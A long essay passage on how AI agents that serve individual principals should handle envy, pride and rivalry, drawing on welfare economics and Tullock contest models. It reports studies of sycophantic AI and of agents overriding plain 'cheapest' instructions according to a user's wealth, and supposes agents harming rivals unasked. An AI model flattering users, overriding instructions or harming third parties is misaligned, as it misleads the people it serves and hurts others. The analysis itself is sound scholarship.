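An unfiltered sum can be very unfair to someone who doesn't care about rank. Take two people with the utilities from the first section, and let the first put a weight of 1 on standing and the second a weight of 0. Then

U1 + U2 = c1 + (c1 − c2) + c2 = 2 × c1

The sum does not depend on c2, the amount the contented person has. A machine that maximises this sum and has 100 units to share will give them all to the person who cares about rank, because that yields a total of 200 and an equal split yields only 100. It would also have no reason to prevent a fire that destroyed everything the contented person owned, since the other person's satisfaction would exactly offset the loss.

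The contented person gets nothing because he doesn't mind what his neighbour has. Anyone who understood the system would also have a reason to cultivate envy or fake it. Setting the weight on standing to zero turns the sum into c1 + c2, in which each person's goods count once. This is a strong argument for a filter in any machine that serves several people.

Excluding wishes for others to do worse makes less difference when everyone cares about standing equally, because the comparisons then cancel out anyway. *Paternalism against Veblen* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2018) reports a similar result for income tax. It compares two imaginary governments. One respects people's wish to consume more than others, and typically sets higher marginal tax rates because one person's consumption lowers other people's standing. The other, a paternalist government, doesn't respect the wish and so doesn't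 count that harm. Yet the two governments' best marginal tax rules are very similar in many cases. A working-paper version links this similarity to particular conditions, such as everyone being equally concerned with standing and comparing themselves with the average.

The likely reason is in the formula. If everyone has the same weight a, an extra unit of income is worth 1 + a to the person who earns it but makes other people worse off by a total of a, because they lose standing, so the net gain is 1. The paternalist also values the unit at 1, because it thinks the earner is wrong to care about standing. Both governments therefore see the same gap between the earner's gain as he judges it and society's gain. When weights differ, the governments can disagree. If only one person cares about rank and nobody minds being behind him, the respectful government has no harm to correct, but the paternalist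 still thinks his concern for rank makes him work too hard.

This agreement depends on a government that considers everybody. An agent with one principal doesn't count the standing other people lose, so their losses don't cancel the principal's gains. Filtering out her wishes for others to do worse can therefore determine whether the agent adds 10 to what she has or destroys 30 of what her rival has.

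Hart's complaint about undercounting still has some force, because being behind can hurt and the filter excludes that pain. A designer could count the distress as part of the person's intrinsic well-being, but then the agent could relieve it by bringing her neighbour down, so the excluded wish would in effect count again. Russell mentions that people dispute whether well-being separates neatly from feelings about others, but sets the dispute aside. A better response might be to let the agent comfort her or help her improve her position, while giving her distress no weight as a reason to take anything from her neighbour.

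### Can an agent tell envy from ambition?

One of Russell's doubts is whether a robot can separate envy from caring, since they have opposite effects on how much weight a person gives to someone else's well-being. Suppose one Alice has a caring factor of 0.6, and her envy and pride add up to 0.2. Her utility is 1.2wA + 0.4wB, where wA is her own well-being and wB is Bob's. Another Alice has a caring factor of one third and no envy or pride, so her utility is wA + ⅓wB. Both count Bob's well-being one third as much as their own, so they will make the same choice between any two outcomes.

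If Robbie removes envy and pride, the envious Alice's weight on Bob rises to 0.6, while the other Alice's weight stays at one third. Robbie would then treat two people differently even though they always make the same choices, and it could never learn which Alice it was serving by watching more choices of the same kind.

Real people's reactions reveal more about their feelings than the formula does. Russell notes that people usually envy visible things such as possessions and status, not well-being as a whole. If Alice resents Bob's new car but is delighted when he recovers from an illness, she has shown both envy and concern for him.

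Ambition is harder to distinguish from envy, because an applicant who feels no envy still has reason to hope that her rival's interview for the same job goes badly. An observer can tell the two motives apart only when the rival's failure would not help her or would leave her worse off, as in the games described in Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, where people can pay to destroy part of another player's money. An agent handling job applications will rarely see such a choice. It could ask the applicant about her motives, but few people will admit to envy.

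Often the agent doesn't need to know whether its principal is ambitious or envious. It can plan as though she cares about rivals' results only when they affect what she gets. An ambitious job applicant loses nothing by this, since she never wanted anyone's ruin for its own sake. An envious applicant still gets help with getting the job, but the agent won't try to make a rival lose his flat after he has already been rejected.

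### What would be lost with pride

This method works less well if the principal wants the rank itself. Suppose a runner tells her coaching agent that she wants to win a 1,500-metre final. Such races are often slow for the first three laps, because leading takes more effort. An agent that considered only her time might have her run hard from the start and finish fifth in a personal best, even though she wanted to win.

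Harsanyi excluded preferences that come from ill will, and his list of them includes envy but not pride. If the runner bears her opponents no ill will, his approach would count her wish. Russell's algebra would exclude it, because pride, like malice, puts a negative weight on somebody else's well-being, whatever the feeling behind it. Harsanyi's approach seems better here, since the other runners chose to race and know that only one of them can win. But it requires a judgment about motives, which the algebra seemed to make unnecessary.

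Russell also worries that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem, especially in their positive forms of self-respect and admiration for others. People take pride in the standing of their political party or football team as well, and Russell thinks a machine that overlooked this would not understand human behaviour. *The Value of Envy* reports that some sociologists find envious motives behind sabotage and harassment, but argues that a wholly negative view of envy rests on an incomplete understanding of it. Envy may lead people to improve themselves, for example when someone who envies a colleague's French starts taking lessons.

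Under the formula, a crude filter could discourage the lessons. With the numbers used earlier, envy and pride raise the weight Alice puts on her own well-being from 1 to 1.7. Suppose an evening of study adds 1 to what she has but makes her tired, a loss of 1.3 that she doesn't compare with anyone else's. She would choose to study because 1.7 is more than 1.3. An agent that had removed E and P would value the gain at only 1 and tell her not to study. This would protect Bob but make Alice less ambitious than she wants to be.

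A gentler filter would keep the 1.7 and only raise the negative weight on Bob to zero. Alice's agent would then help her study as hard as she likes but see no benefit in Bob failing his exam. This version seems more attractive for an agent with one principal. But it does nothing to slow a race, because Bob will also study late if he has the same kind of agent.

### Rivals whose agents have no filter

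A principal might accept all this and still worry about being the only one whose agent ignores spiteful wishes. Russell describes a robot so impartial that it leaves its hungry owner without dinner to help people in Somalia, and remarks that nobody would buy it. An owner gives up much less with an agent that only filters out spite, because it never sacrifices her interests for a stranger's. But she might still not want to buy one if it made her easy for rivals to beat.

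Suppose again that each of two agents can either add 10 to what its principal has or destroy 30 of what the other principal has. The table shows how much the woman gains or loses, first when nothing depends on who is ahead, and then when the principal who ends up ahead also gets a job worth 50. If the principals tie, each has an even chance of getting the job, which counts as 25.

| Her agent | Rival's agent | No prize | Job worth 50 |
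|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 | Adds 10 | +10 | +35 |
| Adds 10 | Destroys 30 | −20 | −20 |
| Destroys 30 | Adds 10 | 0 | +50 |
| Destroys 30 | Destroys 30 | −30 | −5 |

Without a prize, the filter leaves her no worse off. A spiteful rival can hurt her, but whatever his agent does, she ends up with 10 more if her agent adds to what she has than if it destroys what he has. An unfiltered agent would let her take revenge, but it would not protect her from him.

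Revenge might protect a principal who expects to meet her rival again, because the rival may hold back if he expects retaliation. An agent that filters out spiteful wishes can still retaliate for that purpose, since preventing the next attack preserves what its principal has. Russell thinks a policy of deterrence could similarly replace the desire for revenge in human punishment. But spite makes threats easier to believe, because the person making them would enjoy carrying them out. An agent without spite would need some other way to commit itself to retaliating, such as a fixed policy that rivals can see.

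The job changes the result. If the rival's agent adds, the woman gets 50 by destroying and 35 by adding. If his agent destroys, she loses 5 by destroying and 20 by adding. Destroying is better for each principal whatever the other's agent does, so two agents that care only about what their own principals get will both destroy. Each principal then ends up 5 worse off than at the start, when each could have expected to be 35 better off if both agents had added. With the other numbers unchanged, any prize worth more than 20 has this effect.

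Neither agent in this example feels envy or acts on anyone else's, so a filter on such wishes would remove nothing. A ban on sabotage would stop the sabotage, but the agents would compete in other ways because both principals want the only job available.

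## The view that an agent should serve its principal's good, not the wish for rank

Suppose the woman gets the job, and a year later asks her agent to help her win a promotion to head of department over the colleague at the next desk. The promotion would replace work she enjoys with meetings, and she would start comparing herself with the other heads of department, most of whom would earn more than her. An agent that copies her wants will pursue the promotion, while one that aims at her wellbeing, meaning how well her life goes for her, has a reason to warn her that she could get it and be no happier.

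Such a warning can serve her wishes as well as her good. Suppose a man tells his agent to buy an expensive watch to impress people at a school reunion, but nobody there will notice it. Even an agent that cared only about his wants should tell him that. The promotion may be similar. If she would stop wanting it once she learned what the new work was like, she had made a mistake, and Harsanyi's principle already corrects for mistakes. The two kinds of agent disagree only if she hears the warning, believes it and still wants to be above her colleague. The copying agent then helps her, while the other has to decide whether the promotion could be good for her even though she won't enjoy it.

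That depends on what wellbeing is, and philosophers disagree. If it is satisfaction, the promotion is bad for her. If it means getting what she would want when fully informed, the promotion is good for her and the agents agree again. If some things, such as friendship and achievement, are good for people however they feel about them, the agent has to judge whether a rank is an achievement. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines wellbeing broadly, as a person's long-term functioning and life outcomes, without committing to any one philosophical doctrine. This is sensible for advice about smoking, where the doctrines mostly agree, but less helpful for a wish for rank.

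### The case for a candid adviser

The view is most attractive when competing for rank demands a lot of the principal and winning brings her little. If she and her neighbour are competing to have the larger house, an agent that copies her wish for rank will look for a cheap loan to pay for an extension. An agent that cared about her good could work out how many evenings of overtime she would need to work to repay the loan and point out, as a good friend would, that the neighbour can build an extension too.

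Current training methods may discourage this sort of candour. Anderson and colleagues explain that developers commonly have people compare two answers, then train the model to give more answers like the preferred one. They think this works well for computer code but badly for advice about someone's life, where the pleasing answer and the useful one often differ. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, and want developers to consider long-term effects on such things as people's self-worth and sense of purpose. Neither group discusses rank, but the wish for it seems a good example of the problem, since a user can rate her agent on the day she gains the rank she wanted and is unlikely to rate it again three years later.

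Candour may also be unpopular. In user studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective AI 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, against 4.47 for the most flattering version, and were also less satisfied with it. The ordinary assistant, which had no instruction to flatter, did not differ significantly from the flattering versions on either measure. A company whose agent told people to stay out of status races would probably get lower ratings.

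In many competitions, an adviser who cares about the principal should not tell her to drop out. If the other candidates all wear expensive suits to interviews, she may be better off wearing one too. Denton and colleagues expect something similar at work, where AI may raise everyone's expectations of speed and volume until using it becomes a practical necessity. An agent that serves her good can keep her out of a competition for rank itself, but it will usually tell her to keep competing for a job or a place at a good school.

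### Finding the right pond

An agent could help its principal find people among whom she ranks well, instead of telling her to stop caring about rank. *Social status and economic performance* (1998) notes that a person can have several rankings at once, such as one in her profession and another in society at large. Frank built a theory on this in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), whose title alludes to the big fish in a small pond. In *Robert Frank, Status, and Income Redistribution*, Friedman finds it fairly obvious that people care about relative status, and thinks Frank's interesting contribution was to fit this into ordinary economic analysis.

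Henderson's *Status Over Money, Money Over Status* describes one of Frank's puzzles, which is that firms typically pay their least productive workers more than they produce and their most productive workers less. Frank explains this by arguing that workers in effect buy and sell rank. The best workers accept lower pay than they could get elsewhere because they enjoy being near the top. The firm can then pay extra to those near the bottom, who might otherwise leave for a firm where they would rank higher. Cardoso spells out the theory's prediction that workers will pay for high rank. The pay pattern alone is weak evidence for the theory, since employers often base raises on time served, as Henderson observes of government and nonprofit jobs.

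In Langtry's model in *Keeping Up with "The Joneses"* (2023), comparisons with coworkers lead skilled people with the weakest social networks to give up income for a job where they stand out more among their coworkers. Presumably they have fewer people outside work to compare themselves with. If so, an agent might do its principal more good by getting her to join a choir than by finding her a less impressive employer. According to *Implications of the Tradeoff between Inside and Outside Social Status* (2020), people want their peers to think them talented but also want outsiders to see that they belong to a prestigious group, which is harder at a less impressive employer.

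The agent should also be careful about hiding unflattering comparisons. *Which Ponds Do We Choose, and Why?* reports an experiment that offered mid-career Finns information about their income rank. Nearly half cared most about their rank within their occupation, and few cared about their national rank. Their choices suggested that they wanted the information because it was useful, although learning their rank also affected how they felt in the short run. If an agent hides from someone that she earns less than others in her occupation, she may not ask for a raise.

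A bigger problem is the effect on everyone else. Suppose the woman has a skill score of 50 and works with two people who score 60 and 70, while a weaker firm employs two people who score 30 and 40. Each person's lead is their own score minus the average score of the others in their firm. The table shows how each person's lead changes if she moves to the weaker firm.

| Person | Lead before she moves | Lead after she moves |
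|---|---|---|
| The woman (50) | −15 | +15 |
| Old colleague (60) | 0 | −10 |
| Old colleague (70) | +15 | +10 |
| New colleague (30) | −10 | −15 |
| New colleague (40) | +10 | 0 |

She gains 30 and the other four lose 30 between them. Her old colleagues lose because she is no longer below them, and her new ones lose because she is now above them. These leads always add up to zero within a group, so changing groups can only move standing from one person to another. This may still do some good if people who care little about rank end up below people who care a lot, especially if the firm pays them for it, as in Frank's theory, but a choir doesn't pay its weaker singers when a stronger one joins.

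Helping the principal find a different pursuit is more promising. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argues that people can judge how well they do something only by comparing themselves with others. In his example, a man in an isolated mountain village sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150, while his neighbours sink only one. He thinks he is very good until Jerry West, a professional star, comes to the village. Nozick doubts that equalising wealth or position would remove differences in self-esteem, since people would compare themselves in other ways. He thinks a society is better off with many ways for people to compare themselves and no agreement on which matter most, so that more people can find something they do fairly well.

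This avoids the result in the table because people no longer give the same ranking the same importance. If one neighbour is better at chess and the other is a faster runner, and each cares mainly about what he is good at, both can feel ahead. But Nozick wants each person to find a dimension that some other people value too, because it is hard to build self-esteem on a skill that nobody else thinks worth having. How far this approach can work depends on whether the total amount of status can grow.

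### AI-made admirers

A bolder proposal is to create AI companions to serve as admirers. Somebody has to come last in any human group, but an AI companion could take last place, or fill a seat at a concert, without minding. A small circle of companions might be enough, because people compare themselves mainly with those they know and readily treat things that aren't human as persons. If the companions had no experiences at all, every human could have high standing without anyone suffering for it.

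AI systems already give people plenty of approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that AI models endorsed the storyteller's actions in 51% of the personal disputes it tested, all of them cases where human judges had not sided with that person. In its experiments, which involved 1,604 people in all, sycophantic AI decreased prosocial intentions and promoted dependence. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that praise from an AI can improve people's view of themselves at first, but that constant praise may make them overconfident and dependent on it. According to Denton and colleagues, AI companions can relieve loneliness but may also make relationships with people seem like too much effort.

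Better companions might fix these harms. A harder problem is that people learn nothing from guaranteed admiration. Nozick's villager would not learn that he was good at basketball from a crowd that cheered every miss. If the companions could withhold their admiration, some people would fail to win it, and high standing would no longer be available to everyone. And if the companions turned out to have experiences, the proposal would only have shifted low standing from people to them.

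Nozick also imagines a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He thinks most of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them. Someone who agrees will not think that an AI audience makes a pianist's life much better, however happy it makes her. An AI chess opponent of about her own strength seems better, because it lets her improve at something real without another person having to lose.

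### When wellbeing depends on rank

The view's central difficulty is that her rank may really affect how well her life goes. *Which Ponds Do We Choose, and Why?* takes it as known that higher status or income rank gives people pleasure, and rank can also bring useful things such as a better school. To see what follows, put wellbeing in place of utility in the formula from the first section:

W1 = c1 + b(c1 − c2)

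W1 is the principal's wellbeing, and c1 and c2 are again what she and her rival have. b replaces a, her weight on standing. It is how much each unit of lead over her rival actually adds to her wellbeing, compared with one unit of her own goods.

If she overestimates what rank will do for her, b is smaller than a, and the agent that aims at her wellbeing behaves better than the copying agent. In the earlier choice between adding 10 to what she has and destroying 30 of what the rival has, with a at 1 and b at 0.25, the copying agent still destroys. The agent that aims at her wellbeing adds, because adding is worth 12.5 and destroying only 7.5. But if it could destroy 60, it would, because that would be worth 15. As with a, any b above zero gives the agent some reason to harm him, and once it has no way left to improve what she has, it will prefer any loss to him over doing nothing.

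For some people, b may be larger than a. A modest woman might not care about rank, so a is 0, but her health and prospects might suffer when she falls behind, so b is 0.5. The agent can add 10 to what she has, which improves her wellbeing by 15, or destroy 40 of what the rival has, which improves it by 20. An agent that shared her wants would never harm the rival, since his loss is worth nothing to her, but one that aimed only at her good would harm him, and she might be horrified to find out. An agent that serves someone's good instead of her wishes can therefore be more willing to harm others than she is.

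A filter on wishes for others to do worse doesn't obviously solve this, since she has no such wish. Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill doesn't obviously solve it either, because goodwill towards this woman would include wanting her to be healthy. The reason to spare the rival has to come from what the agent owes him. Anderson and colleagues accept something like this in general terms, since they want a wellbeing mode to have added constraints against harming other people. An agent could instead maximise W1 + W2. If b is the same for both people, the comparisons would cancel out and the agent would have no reason to destroy anything. But it would be serving the rival as much as its principal.

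### Guessing what is good for someone

An agent that aims at someone's good also has to work out what that is, often from limited information. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested what AI agents do with such information. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, employment, health, life events and neighbourhood. Each Alex asked for a flight, a health insurance plan or a doctoral programme in computer science, and the agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. Depending on the trial, the agent could look up Alex's profile, read some or all of ten emails in Alex's inbox, or see no personal information. Rich and poor users made the same requests and faced the same prices, so any differences between their recommendations had to come from what the agent had learned about them.

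In about 325,000 trials with 13 models, eight models picked more expensive options for rich users in every area that produced reliable data. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect. When it could look up the user's whole profile, it recommended flights that cost $198 more on average for rich users than for poor users, and insurance that cost $284 more a month. Hiding financial details reduced the gap for flights to $4. Hiding other details could widen the gap. When GPT-5.5 could not see the user's employment, its gap for insurance rose from $122 to $171 a month.

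A more expensive seat may suit a rich traveller, and Priyanshu and colleagues did not measure whether the recommendations would make anyone better off. The failure is clearer when Alex asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, though one flight on the list cost $91. For GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, the gap was only about $20. Agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the agents took "cheapest" to mean cheap for somebody with Alex's money. When the request named a maximum price, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

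The experiment shows that an agent's picture of its user can override a plain instruction. It doesn't establish what an agent meant to look after its principal's wellbeing would do for a real person, because nobody had told these agents to look after Alex's wellbeing and the users were imaginary. The results for doctoral programmes are especially worrying for the idea that an agent should choose its principal's pond. Rich users tended to get higher-ranked departments, while poor users tended to get fully funded programmes. An agent that looks for the pond where its principal will do well may send her wherever people with her income usually go.

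Even if the agent guesses correctly, it isn't obvious that it should decide. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI should support human flourishing, but warns against systems that steer people in ways they cannot see or treat wellbeing as a single thing to maximise. Anderson and colleagues propose that users choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would give reasons for any pushback, and the user could overrule it. A coach would tell the woman why the promotion might disappoint her, then help her apply if she still wanted it. This seems the right way to treat an adult, but it removes most of the difference between this view and the first, because her wish prevails whenever it conflicts with her good.

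### Whether rivalry gives life meaning

Some conservative critics of AI alignment object to smoothing such conflicts away at all. They think people's values inevitably clash, and that these clashes are part of what gives life meaning. In their view, people grow by running into limits and putting up with disappointment, as children do with their parents' rules. If AI removed every source of friction, status would be merely decorative, and nobody would have to compromise or persevere. The critics would prefer AI to help communities keep their norms and manage, but not eliminate, their disputes. They draw on agonistic democracy, a school of political thought which holds that institutions should contain conflict rather than abolish it.

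One reply is that this criticism would also count against markets, mediation and democracy, which all exist partly to resolve conflicts efficiently. The critics answer that they worry about solutions that bypass the people involved, and don't value conflict for its own sake. Another reply is that people tolerate deep disagreement today because they depend on one another and no individual can overpower the rest. Very capable AI might change both conditions, and communities that kept their old norms might lose out to those that dropped them. The critics have no worked-out answer to this, and say they are offering a direction rather than a plan.

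They have a better answer to the suggestion that AI will make everything so abundant that people have little left to fight over. They expect people to find new scarce things to compete for, and point out that former luxuries, such as access to a washing machine, now seem like minimum requirements. This is plausible for rank at least, since only one person can be first, however wealthy everyone becomes.

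Their argument is convincing for contests that people would enter again even after losing, such as the runner's 1,500-metre final, but much less so for someone who comes last at everything and never chose to compete. It also counts against agents that serve the wish for rank. If an agent wins a promotion for its principal while she is asleep, it bypasses her struggle at least as much as an agent that talks her out of wanting the promotion. Someone who values rivalry for the struggle should want the agent to help the principal practise for the interview and leave the competing to her.

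## The view that the harm comes from the contest, not from the agent

An agent that helps its principal practise for an interview tells no lies and takes nothing from anyone. But if her rival's agent helps him practise too, both candidates give up several evenings and their chances stay the same, much as when all of Frank's job candidates bought expensive suits.

On this view, neither agent did anything wrong. The loss comes from a contest that gives a single prize to whoever does best, so everyone has a reason to do a little more than the others. People who hold this view don't excuse forged references, which are wrong in any contest. They claim that even honest, considerate agents would leave their principals worse off, and that improving the agents won't help much while the contest stays the same. A simple model shows how large such losses can be and what agents add to them.

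### Tullock's contest

The economist Gordon Tullock studied people who spend money to win a privilege, such as a monopoly, without producing anything useful. In his model, a contestant's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort. If the woman puts in 30 units and her only rival puts in 10, she wins three times out of four. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys economists' work on this idea, including applications to lawsuits, lobbying and research grants. *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (2018) explains that the formula can also describe a prize that contestants divide in proportion to their efforts. This version may describe competition for admiration better than competition for a job.

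Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each unit of effort costs 1. If the woman puts in x and her rival puts in y, her expected net gain is

100 · x/(x + y) − x

Extra effort raises her chance of winning at a rate of y/(x + y)², so she gains by adding effort until 100y/(x + y)² falls to 1, the cost of another unit. The rival does the same. Because they have the same prize and the same costs, they put in equal amounts, and the condition becomes 25/x = 1, so each puts in 25. An even chance of the prize is worth 50, so each nets 25.

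If both had put in 1, they would have had the same chances and netted 49 each. But neither could count on the other to do that, because the best response to a rival who puts in 1 is to put in 9 and net 81.

Dissipation is the share of a prize's value that contestants together spend trying to win it. Here it is one half, and it rises with the number of contestants. With n contestants, each spends 100(n − 1)/n², so ten applicants spend 9 each, or 90 in total, and net 1 each on average. Real people may do worse than the model predicts. *That's the ticket* lists experiments with Tullock contests and how far people overbid in them, that is, spent more than predicted.

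### When contestants can buy agents

Now suppose the woman has an AI agent that halves her cost of effort, so a unit costs her 0.5 while her rival still pays 1. She adds effort until 100y/(x + y)² equals 0.5, and he adds effort until 100x/(x + y)² equals 1. Dividing the first condition by the second gives x = 2y. She puts in 44.4 units and he puts in 22.2, so her chance of winning rises to two thirds. Each spends 22.2. Her net gain rises from 25 to 44.4, and his falls from 25 to 11.1.

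He will want an agent too. Once both have one, each puts in 50 units at a cost of 25, has an even chance of winning and nets 25. Their costs, chances and net gains are the same as before either had an agent, but the employer now has 100 units of application to judge instead of 50.

So far the agents have been free. If an agent costs 10, the net gains are as follows, with the woman's first.

| | Rival has no agent | Rival buys an agent |
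|---|---|---|
| She has no agent | 25, 25 | 11.1, 34.4 |
| She buys an agent | 34.4, 11.1 | 15, 15 |

If the rival has no agent, buying one raises her net gain from 25 to 34.4. If he has one, buying raises it from 11.1 to 15. Buying is therefore her best choice whatever he does, and the same is true for him. Both buy, and each ends up with 15 instead of the 25 each would have had if neither had bought. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

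An agent that follows any of the other views about what agents should do will still tell the woman to buy, because she is better off buying. This is true whether the agent serves her wishes, ignores any spite she feels or cares only about her good.

More powerful agents wouldn't help the contestants either. If an agent cut the cost of effort by nine tenths instead of half, and both contestants had one, each would put in 250 units and still spend 25. But a contestant without an agent would net only 0.8 against a rival who had one. So a seller with no competitors could charge 24, and both would still buy, leaving them with 1 each. If sellers competed and the price fell to almost nothing, each contestant would net about 25 again, but the employer would have 500 units to read.

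In a larger field, agents can also lead people to drop out. Suppose one of ten applicants gets an agent that halves her costs. Her chance of winning rises from 10% to about 53%, and each other applicant's falls to about 5%. If a second applicant gets one, Corchón's conditions for taking part imply that the remaining eight do best not to apply. The two with agents put in 100 units of effort between them, so another applicant's first unit would be worth at most 1, which is what it costs, and further units would be worth less.

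If agents cost 10, three of the ten applicants will buy one. Each buyer gains 11.1 before paying for the agent and 1.1 afterwards. A fourth buyer would cut each buyer's gain before the fee to 6.25, less than the agent costs. The ten applicants used to net 10 between them, and now they net 3.3, all of which goes to the three with agents.

Still, this view defends principals and their agents more convincingly than it defends the companies that develop the agents. A customer who went without an agent would be left with only 11.1. A company that supplies both contestants in the table is in effect choosing between 25 for each of them, and 15 for each of them plus 20 in fees for itself. One company holding back may not help much, though, because a competitor could sell either contestant an agent. Only a rule or agreement covering both contestants would keep them at 25.

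### Agents that copy the wish to be ahead

These agents cared only about what their own principals would end up with. Suppose instead that each agent copies its principal's wish for standing, using the formula from the first section:

U1 = c1 + a(c1 − c2)

In the contest, c1 is the woman's expected net gain, c2 is her rival's, and a is the weight she puts on standing. A unit of effort again costs 1, so that the effect of her wish for standing stays separate from the effect of cheaper effort.

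With a = 1, the formula becomes 2c1 − c2. Raising its principal's chance of winning by one percentage point adds 1 to c1 and takes 1 from c2, so the agent counts it as a gain of 3. Spending 1 lowers c1 by 1, which the agent counts as a loss of 2. It therefore adds effort until 3 × 100y/(x + y)² equals 2. If both agents do this, the condition becomes 75/x = 2, so each puts in 37.5. Each principal has an even chance of winning and nets 12.5, half as much as before. They are worse off even by their own judgment, which includes the wish for standing, because neither is ahead of the other.

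For other weights, the 3 becomes 1 + 2a and the 2 becomes 1 + a, which gives

x = 25(1 + 2a)/(1 + a)

As a grows without limit, (1 + 2a)/(1 + a) approaches 2. Each principal's spending then approaches 50, and their combined spending approaches the value of the prize. Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, get the same amounts from a model in which each contestant puts a negative weight on the other's payoff. They add that in some forms of competition between firms, by contrast, a little mutual spite can leave both sides with more money.

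Spending stops at 50 because the agent cares about its principal's lead, and every unit it spends reduces that lead. This limit disappears if the comparison covers only what other people can see. Suppose two neighbours with a = 1 compare their houses but not the overtime that paid for them. One percentage point is still worth 3 to each agent, but spending 1 now costs only 1. Each agent spends 75 on a prize worth 100, and each neighbour loses 25 on average.

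These results weaken the claim that the harm comes only from the contest. When both principals have a weight of 1 and compare everything, they spend a total of 75, and 25 of that comes from the wish that the agents copied. The gentler filter on wishes for others to do worse would save this 25. It turns 2c1 − c2 into 2c1, and doubling gains and costs together doesn't change how much effort is worthwhile, so each agent spends 25 again. But the filter can't save the other 50, which two agents with no interest in standing would also spend.

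In this two-person contest, a principal nets more money with a filtered agent, whether or not the rival's agent copies his wish to be ahead. If the rival's agent does copy it, the woman nets 16 with a filtered agent and 12.5 with a copying one. If it doesn't, she nets 25 with a filtered agent and 24 with a copying one. But filtering lowers her chance of winning. Her filtered agent wins only 40% of the time against a copying one, which matters a great deal if first place is what she really wants.

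Agents might also come to behave spitefully without anyone asking them to. If people drop agents that do worse than their rivals' and copy those that do better, an agent can spread by hurting its rivals more than it hurts itself. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, study behaviour that survives this kind of selection and find that contestants may spend more in total than the prize is worth. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, notes that a limited number of contestants always spend less in total than the prize is worth if they respond as well as they can to each other and don't choose their efforts at random.

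### Choosing what an agent wants

A principal may also be able to choose what her agent wants. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a two-stage "preference selection game" in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain with each other. A principal may do best by giving her agent preferences that differ from her own.

The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that someone can gain an advantage by sending an agent with different incentives to bargain for them. Suppose two people must agree on how to divide 100 or get nothing. If one sends an agent that prefers no deal to getting less than 60, and the other person knows this, the other person does best to accept 40. But if both send agents like this, the agents can't agree and both people get nothing.

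People have always been able to hire a stubborn lawyer, but only from among the lawyers who exist, and even a stubborn lawyer may eventually want to stop bargaining. Hadfield and Koh point out that people can in principle choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely. They warn that this could lead to a "race to the bottom" in which the agents destroy what they are bargaining over. They present this as a danger that economists should study, not as a forecast.

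Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analysed a similar game between companies. Each owner cares only about profit but hires a manager and decides how to reward him. They found that owners almost never tell their managers to maximise profit. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, an owner does better to reward her manager partly for sales. Her manager then produces more than a profit-maximising manager would, and the rival manager, who knows about this reward, produces less. But both owners do this, so both firms produce too much.

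Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, found the same incentive for people whose software agents learn by playing against each other. In their example, two firms each tell an agent their production costs, and the agents then decide how much to produce. A firm can make its agent compete more aggressively by understating its costs. If both firms report honestly, each earns 100. If only one understates its costs, it can earn 112.5, while the other earns 56.25. When each understates its costs by the amount most profitable for it, both earn 72.

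The firms' customers benefit from this, because higher output lowers the price. But customers can lose from the same kind of game when firms compete by setting prices. Fershtman and Judd found that owners then want managers who are less eager to sell, since a manager who keeps his price high encourages the other firm to do the same. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, consider owners who can reward managers for a mixture of their own firm's profit and the rival's, which amounts to choosing the manager's weight on standing. If owners have enough control over their managers' incentives, the outcome is the same whether the firms compete on price or on quantity.

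In Tullock's contest, whether a principal gains by choosing a keener agent depends on the number of contestants. If there are two with the same costs, a principal who cares only about money gains nothing. When each side puts in 25 units and she puts in slightly more, her rival has no reason to change his effort, so she pays for the extra effort without deterring him. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) similarly notes that letting one of two contestants move first does not change the outcome.

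A third contestant changes this. Suppose each principal can tell her agent to act as if the prize were worth more than 100, and the agents know what the others have been told. If all three principals give the true value, each puts in 22.2 and nets 11.1. If one of them tells her agent that the prize is worth 150, the other two agents cut back, and she nets 12.5 while the others net 6.25 each. When all three choose their best instructions, each tells her agent that the prize is worth 120 and nets only 6.7. With ten contestants, each nets about 0.12 instead of 1. The woman and her nine rivals could therefore have good reason to make their agents keener than they are, even if none of them cares about rank.

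This only works if rivals can find out an agent's goals. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's incentives, partly because managers who compete repeatedly would learn them. A job applicant's agent may never meet the other agents or see their instructions, in which case it cannot intimidate them.

Competition between users doesn't always leave them worse off. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, both users do better by misleading their own agents than by being honest with them. Some experiments also suggest that people don't set out to make their agents as aggressive as possible. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), people have bargained more fairly through agents they programmed in advance than in person, perhaps because they couldn't react angrily in the middle of the game. But in other research it mentions, delegating made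 people more selfish or led them to cheat. The theory shows that principals can have a reason to choose aggressive agents, but whether they will is still uncertain.

### Tired people and careful judges

The basic model makes every unit of effort cost the same, but people get tired, and a tenth evening spent on an application is harder than the first. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives a formula for dissipation when N equal contestants have costs that rise with effort to the power γ:

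(1/γ) × (N − 1)/N

With two contestants and γ = 1, this gives one half, as before. With γ = 2, where doubling effort quadruples its cost, it gives one quarter, so each contestant spends only 12.5 and nets 37.5.

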